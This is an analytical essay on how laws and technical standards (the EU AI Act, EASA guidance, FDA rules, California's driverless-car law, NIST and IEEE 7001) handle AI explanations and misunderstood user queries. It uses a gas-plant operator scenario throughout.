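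The X-ray trial is harder for the defenders to dismiss, because its designers chose heatmaps they thought would fool no one. If defenders call every failed explanation uncheckable, no trial could count against them, so they need to define "checkable" before the trial starts. For the gas plant, it could mean that an operator can compare the stated reason with an independent instrument in four seconds.

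Explanations may also be more useful to people who inspect a system before anyone relies on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Researchers who examined its workings could see that it would go wrong if visiting habits changed. They had plenty of time and were looking for faults, unlike an operator responding to an alarm.

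A trial could test the two claims against each other by giving operators the same correct and incorrect recommendations with one of two explanations of equal length: a reading and an independent instrument to check it against, or a statement that the pattern resembles past leaks. If the critics are right, operators will accept more incorrect advice with either explanation. If the defenders are right, the checkable explanation will reduce acceptance of incorrect advice without reducing acceptance of correct advice. None of the studies above made this comparison, but the gas-plant team could add it to its trial by writing one more message for each alarm.

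## What laws and technical standards require

Few laws or standards would require the gas-plant team to run a trial like that. Most require that people be able to understand a system's output, but don't specify how many must understand it or how quickly. Even fewer cover what a system should do when it misunderstands a person.

Statutes, regulatory guidance and technical standards differ in how binding they are. A statute binds everyone it covers. Guidance describes how a regulator expects to apply the law, and a company can try to persuade the regulator to accept a different approach. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

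### The European Union

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One of its annexes lists high-risk uses, including use as a safety component in the supply of gas, water and electricity. The gas plant's assistant would probably count as high-risk if the plant feeds the public network.

Under Article 13, the company that develops the system (the provider) must make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and any features that help to explain its output. The provider owes these duties to the deployer, in this case the plant's owner, who may or may not pass the information on to the operator at the console.

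Article 14 applies more directly to operators because it covers the people who oversee the system. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Neither article expressly requires the system to give a reason for each recommendation, so a provider could argue that a good manual and a clear screen are enough.

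The EU AI Act has no rule for queries that a system can't interpret. Article 15 comes closest, by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. An ambiguous question might count as an error or inconsistency, but the article doesn't require the system to ask what the person meant. A lawyer could also argue from Article 14 that the plant controller couldn't correctly interpret "19 hours" because the screen didn't show which question it answered. That reading is reasonable, but the article doesn't state it explicitly.

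Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk system's output, such as a person refused a loan. It does not give operators this right. An affected person can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so a neighbour evacuated on the gas-plant assistant's advice could not use it. EU and UK data protection laws give individuals a similar right to an explanation of automated decisions with a significant impact (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025, *Explain Yourself*).

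The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They would have taken effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Critical infrastructure is in the first group, according to the National Law Review. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions to the Act's text in colour.

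The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the delay does not extend to other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people. The main one is to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. This is the Act's only duty written specifically for conversation, and it does not address whether the system understood what the person said.

The EU's less well-known Machinery Regulation of 2023, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines that have evolving behaviour and some autonomy to respond to people adequately and appropriately, and to communicate comprehensibly what they are going to do and why. A machine can't respond adequately to an instruction it has misread, so this duty covers misunderstandings as well as failures to explain. But the regulation does not define "adequately", and it might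 not cover the gas-plant assistant, which is software that only gives advice. The Omnibus amended this regulation and the EU's main aviation law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

### Aviation

The AI Act affects aircraft systems only indirectly, because its Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that rule-makers must take the high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already begun to set out its expectations. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, covers both of this section's questions in more detail than any other instrument here. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it may refer to those objectives when it certifies a particular project.

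The paper sorts systems by how much they do. Level 1A systems improve the information a person receives, and Level 1B systems help a person decide. At Level 2, the system and the person work as a team, and the system may act. The objectives for explaining outputs to users start at Level 1B, where an adviser like the gas-plant assistant would belong.

For each relevant output, the applicant must work out what needs explaining and present the explanation clearly and unambiguously. An explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. The 43-word message that named features without their values would not meet this criterion. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the goal, the reasoning, the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-offs between safety and cost, and the sources of the data. It gives the example of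 two pilots who need to know they are using the same source of weather information.

EASA also says pilots should learn in training how the system works, which it calls "latent explainability". If a system could lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because this changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and says the explanation can come afterwards. This position is stricter than the evidence supports for very short reasons, such as the two gas readings in the plant's message, which an applicant who followed it literally might leave out.

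EASA's text has two other weaknesses. It requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid but doesn't suggest how to comply, as it does for the objectives on relevance, detail and timing, even though validity is the hardest of these properties to check. It also suggests that a person with low trust might request more detail to build trust and accept the decision, which is the wrong aim if the system is unreliable.

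The objectives for spoken language require a system to process the user's requests and acknowledge the user's intent. EASA adds that the language interface should be transparent enough for the user to easily spot a misinterpretation, which a read-back would achieve. The system should detect signs of a possible misunderstanding, such as several similar requests in a short time or a correction soon after an exchange. Once it has confirmed a misunderstanding, it should be able to resolve it, for example by asking a question, adding context or switching to a display.

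The system should also assess how well the dialogue is going. If speech recognition degrades in a noisy cockpit, the system should announce that it will suspend speech and state which other means of communication to use. Just muting speech is "neither sufficient nor acceptable". The system also has to recognise the intention behind a gesture, ignore movements that weren't meant for it, and acknowledge the ones that were.

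Under other objectives, a Level 2 system should be able to process and act on a user's rejection of its proposal, and on arguments the user puts forward. This addresses the hazard at the gas plant that the system might ignore an operator's objection.

These objectives have three gaps that matter for operator confusion:

- They cover speech and gestures, but the plant controller typed her question about pump two. The general rules on cockpit design would still apply to a typed query in an aircraft, but the detailed objectives on misunderstanding would not.
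- EASA developed its new human-factors objectives for Level 2. A system that only advises would owe its user an explanation but apparently not the ability to detect and resolve a misunderstanding.
- The two objectives on detecting misunderstandings are worded for cases in which the user misunderstands the system. The reverse case depends mainly on the acknowledgement of intent and on the user noticing that it is wrong.

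EASA would also have applicants record enough data to identify when communication between the system and the user was degraded. It accepts that this may require recording voices or images of what people do at their workstations. After the Cali crash, investigators could not tell which pilot had entered "R". Investigators could use data of this kind to answer such questions.

The rules that will follow are still being developed. NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal of November 2025, sets out detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act (EASA, 2026). A second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which adds more types of AI and systems that work with little or no human presence. It was open for comment until 12 August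 (EASA, 2026).

The conference paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they have addressed alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. None of the questions covers what the system does when it misunderstands the user, although Issue 02 has several pages on the subject.

### The United States

Unlike the European rules, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rule on clinical software determines which products the agency regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Developers may still sell software that fails this test, but as a medical device under FDA oversight.

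FDA guidance describes what a clinician needs for such a review. The developer should state the intended use and patient group, and explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data the developer used and how well the software performed in validation. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data, which is the closest the guidance comes to addressing misunderstood queries. This check would catch a missing patient weight, but not a question about one drug that the software misinterpreted as being about another.

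The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions, such as software that warns of a possible stroke, fails the test because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. So when time is short, the agency does not accept an explanation in place of its own scrutiny. By the same reasoning, a plant whose operator has eight seconds to read a message should require evidence that the recommendations are reliable, however good the message is.

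In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its guidance on software that gives one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The 2022 version had treated such software as a medical device. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The independent review then matters more, because the clinician has no alternatives on the screen to compare with the recommendation. A reason to choose it over the option she expected would help, but the test does not specifically require one.

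California law sets the clearest duty to respond to a person who isn't a trained user. After emergency crews had trouble with robotaxis, the state passed Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026. Each driverless car must have a two-way voice device that lets nearby crews reach a remote human operator. Emergency officials can also message the manufacturer to mark an area to avoid, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay out of that area.

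This law gives firefighters a person to talk to in case a car fails to understand them. A separate state regulation requires manufacturers to certify that their cars can comply with the vehicle code, which includes obeying officers' signals, so the cars must still be able to recognise a raised hand. An inspector can also measure compliance with the two-minute limit. But the law doesn't entitle crews to be told what the car is doing or why, so officers who see an empty car drive away from a traffic stop still have to ask the remote operator.

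The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works, and the methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. The principle concerns general knowledge of the system rather than the reason for a particular recommendation. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly show the system's status. A display that met this interface requirement might have shown the Patriot tactical director that his units were in automatic mode. The directive does not require a weapon system to check what an ambiguous order means before carrying it out.

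### Technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The first principle is that a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, though NIST says this alone sets no standard of quality. The second is that the intended recipient can understand the explanation, and the third is that the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output (faithfulness). Separating these principles helps an assessor because a supplier can meet the first while failing the other two.

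The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. NIST gives the example of a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, it should indicate that it found no bird, rather than name the closest species. An assistant that displays "'Bleed down' not recognised" follows this principle. But the principle depends on the system detecting when it has reached its limits, so it would not prevent a confident misreading such as the one that produced "19 hours".

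IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, turns transparency into levels that an assessor can check. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, which include users, accident investigators and the public. For users, the steps are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets | At the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No information about how the assistant works |
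| 1 | Written information with example scenarios | A manual that works through three past leaks |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulator in which she can rehearse alarms |
| 3 | An immediate explanation of the latest action, on request | "Why line 4?" |
| 4 | An answer about what the system would do in a given situation | "What would you recommend if line 3 were shut?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user and the context | Reasons that change as the leak develops |

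IEEE 7001 lets a buyer or regulator decide which level of transparency a system needs, so a contract that requires "compliance with IEEE 7001" without specifying a level requires very little. A higher level isn't always better for an operator, since continuous explanation could overload her during an alarm. Level 3 requires a system to answer questions such as "Why line 4?" But the levels measure what a system makes available, so one that mistook the question for "Why line 3?" and explained that line could still have the required function.

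*TS 6254* (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in September 2025, is the most recent of the three standards. It describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of various groups, and gives guidance on which method suits each objective and stage of a system's life. Its table of contents lists the AI user first among those groups. It is a technical specification, which standards bodies publish when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full international standard. Engineers can use it to choose a method, but its scope does not include a threshold for assessors to decide whether a system passes.

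### Whether duties on queries are rarer

The table compares these instruments. "None" means the text contains no specific duty, although a general duty of safety may still apply.

| Instrument | Person protected | Duty on queries | Duty on explanations | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | The organisation using the system, and its overseers | Resilience to errors arising from interaction with people | Output that people can interpret correctly | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself; no pass mark |
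| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | None | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated |
| Machinery Regulation | People working with the machine | Respond adequately and appropriately | Communicate what the machine will do and why | Conformity assessment; no pass mark |
| EASA Issue 02 | Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers | Acknowledge intent, detect and resolve misunderstandings | Clear, relevant, timely and valid explanations | Suggested means for many objectives, but not for validity |
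| FDA guidance | Clinicians | None, apart from flagging missing or unexpected data | A basis the clinician can independently review | Developer's judgement, which the FDA can challenge |
| California's driverless-car law | Emergency crews | A voice link to a person; cars directed away within two minutes | None | Working equipment and a time limit |
| Defense Department principle and directive | Military personnel | None | Appropriate understanding and a readable interface | Internal testing and review |
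| NIST's four principles | Whoever receives the explanation | Operate only within design limits and with enough confidence | Reasons that are understandable and accurate | None; voluntary |
| IEEE 7001 | Users and four other groups | None | A chosen level from 0 to 5 | An assessor checks the level |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Users and other groups | None in its scope | Methods for meeting each group's objectives | None; guidance only |

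Nine of the ten rows contain a duty or recommendation to make something understandable, but only three directly address how a system responds to a person. Of those three, the Machinery Regulation doesn't define an adequate response, EASA's paper isn't binding, and California's law mainly brings in a human.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the last three rows were included for their content on explainability or transparency. Without them, the count is still six out of seven against three out of seven, so duties on queries are rarer in laws and guidance on AI. A team can still find principles for handling queries in the older usability literature, including other standards that deal with dialogue. For example, ISO 9241-110, a general standard on how people interact with computers, includes tolerance of user errors among its principles.

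Rights to an explanation don't address misread queries, perhaps partly because these rights grew out of concern for people refused a loan or a job, who usually never put a question to the system. Legislators may also treat misread queries as an accuracy problem, which the AI Act covers separately. But a supplier can report high accuracy by counting only the questions the system understood correctly.

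None of the laws or standards above requires software to ask for clarification as plainly as aviation's radio rules require it of pilots and controllers. The gas-plant team would have to write that duty into the contract, as in its sample requirements.

### Compliance on paper

Suppose the assistant's provider supplies an 80-page manual that accurately describes the model, adds the 43-word explanation to every recommendation, teaches a one-hour course on over-reliance and fits a stop button. It could plausibly argue that it meets Articles 13 and 14, even though the operator with eight seconds to read would be no better off. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to test that argument before the system goes on sale.

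The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explainability mainly serves the people who design and repair a system, and matters far less to those who use it. In his view, a soldier needs to predict when a weapon will work or fail, and can learn this in training without knowing why. Wood compares such systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers work with them without being able to fully explain their behaviour. He also warns that calling a system explainable may suggest that people can use it with little risk of mistakes.

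Wood accepts that explainability has value but cautions against overrating it. That caution fits the clinical trials, in which explanations did little to protect people from bad advice. His case for prediction is strongest for a system that does one narrow task under familiar conditions. It is weaker when a recommendation depends on the day's readings, because an operator who knows how often the assistant is wrong still can't tell whether it is wrong now.

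Regulators have reasons for not prescribing a method. EASA points out that AI covers many technologies and applications. It says the evidence it requires should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. The research is also unsettled, and EASA says it will complete its means of compliance as research projects and industry standards deliver results. A law requiring heatmaps in 2020 would have committed hospitals to a method that later failed to protect clinicians from biased models.

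These reasons justify leaving the method open, but regulators can still specify the result. California's law sets a two-minute limit and lets manufacturers decide how to meet it. A regulator could likewise require that operators correctly judge whether a recommendation is sound in a stated share of realistic trials, set a separate limit on how often they accept wrong advice, and allow any display that meets both requirements. Choosing the figures would be difficult because a share that is safe for a temperature chart could be dangerously low for a gas leak, and one agency may oversee hundreds of kinds of system.

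The organisation that runs the system knows its own hazards and deadlines, so it is better placed to set such requirements. The gas plant's requirement that operators tell a leak from a faulty detector within ten seconds in at least 90% of trials would give the phrase "correctly interpret" in Article 14 a meaning that an inspector could test. The plant could put the same requirement in its supplier contract without waiting for December 2027.
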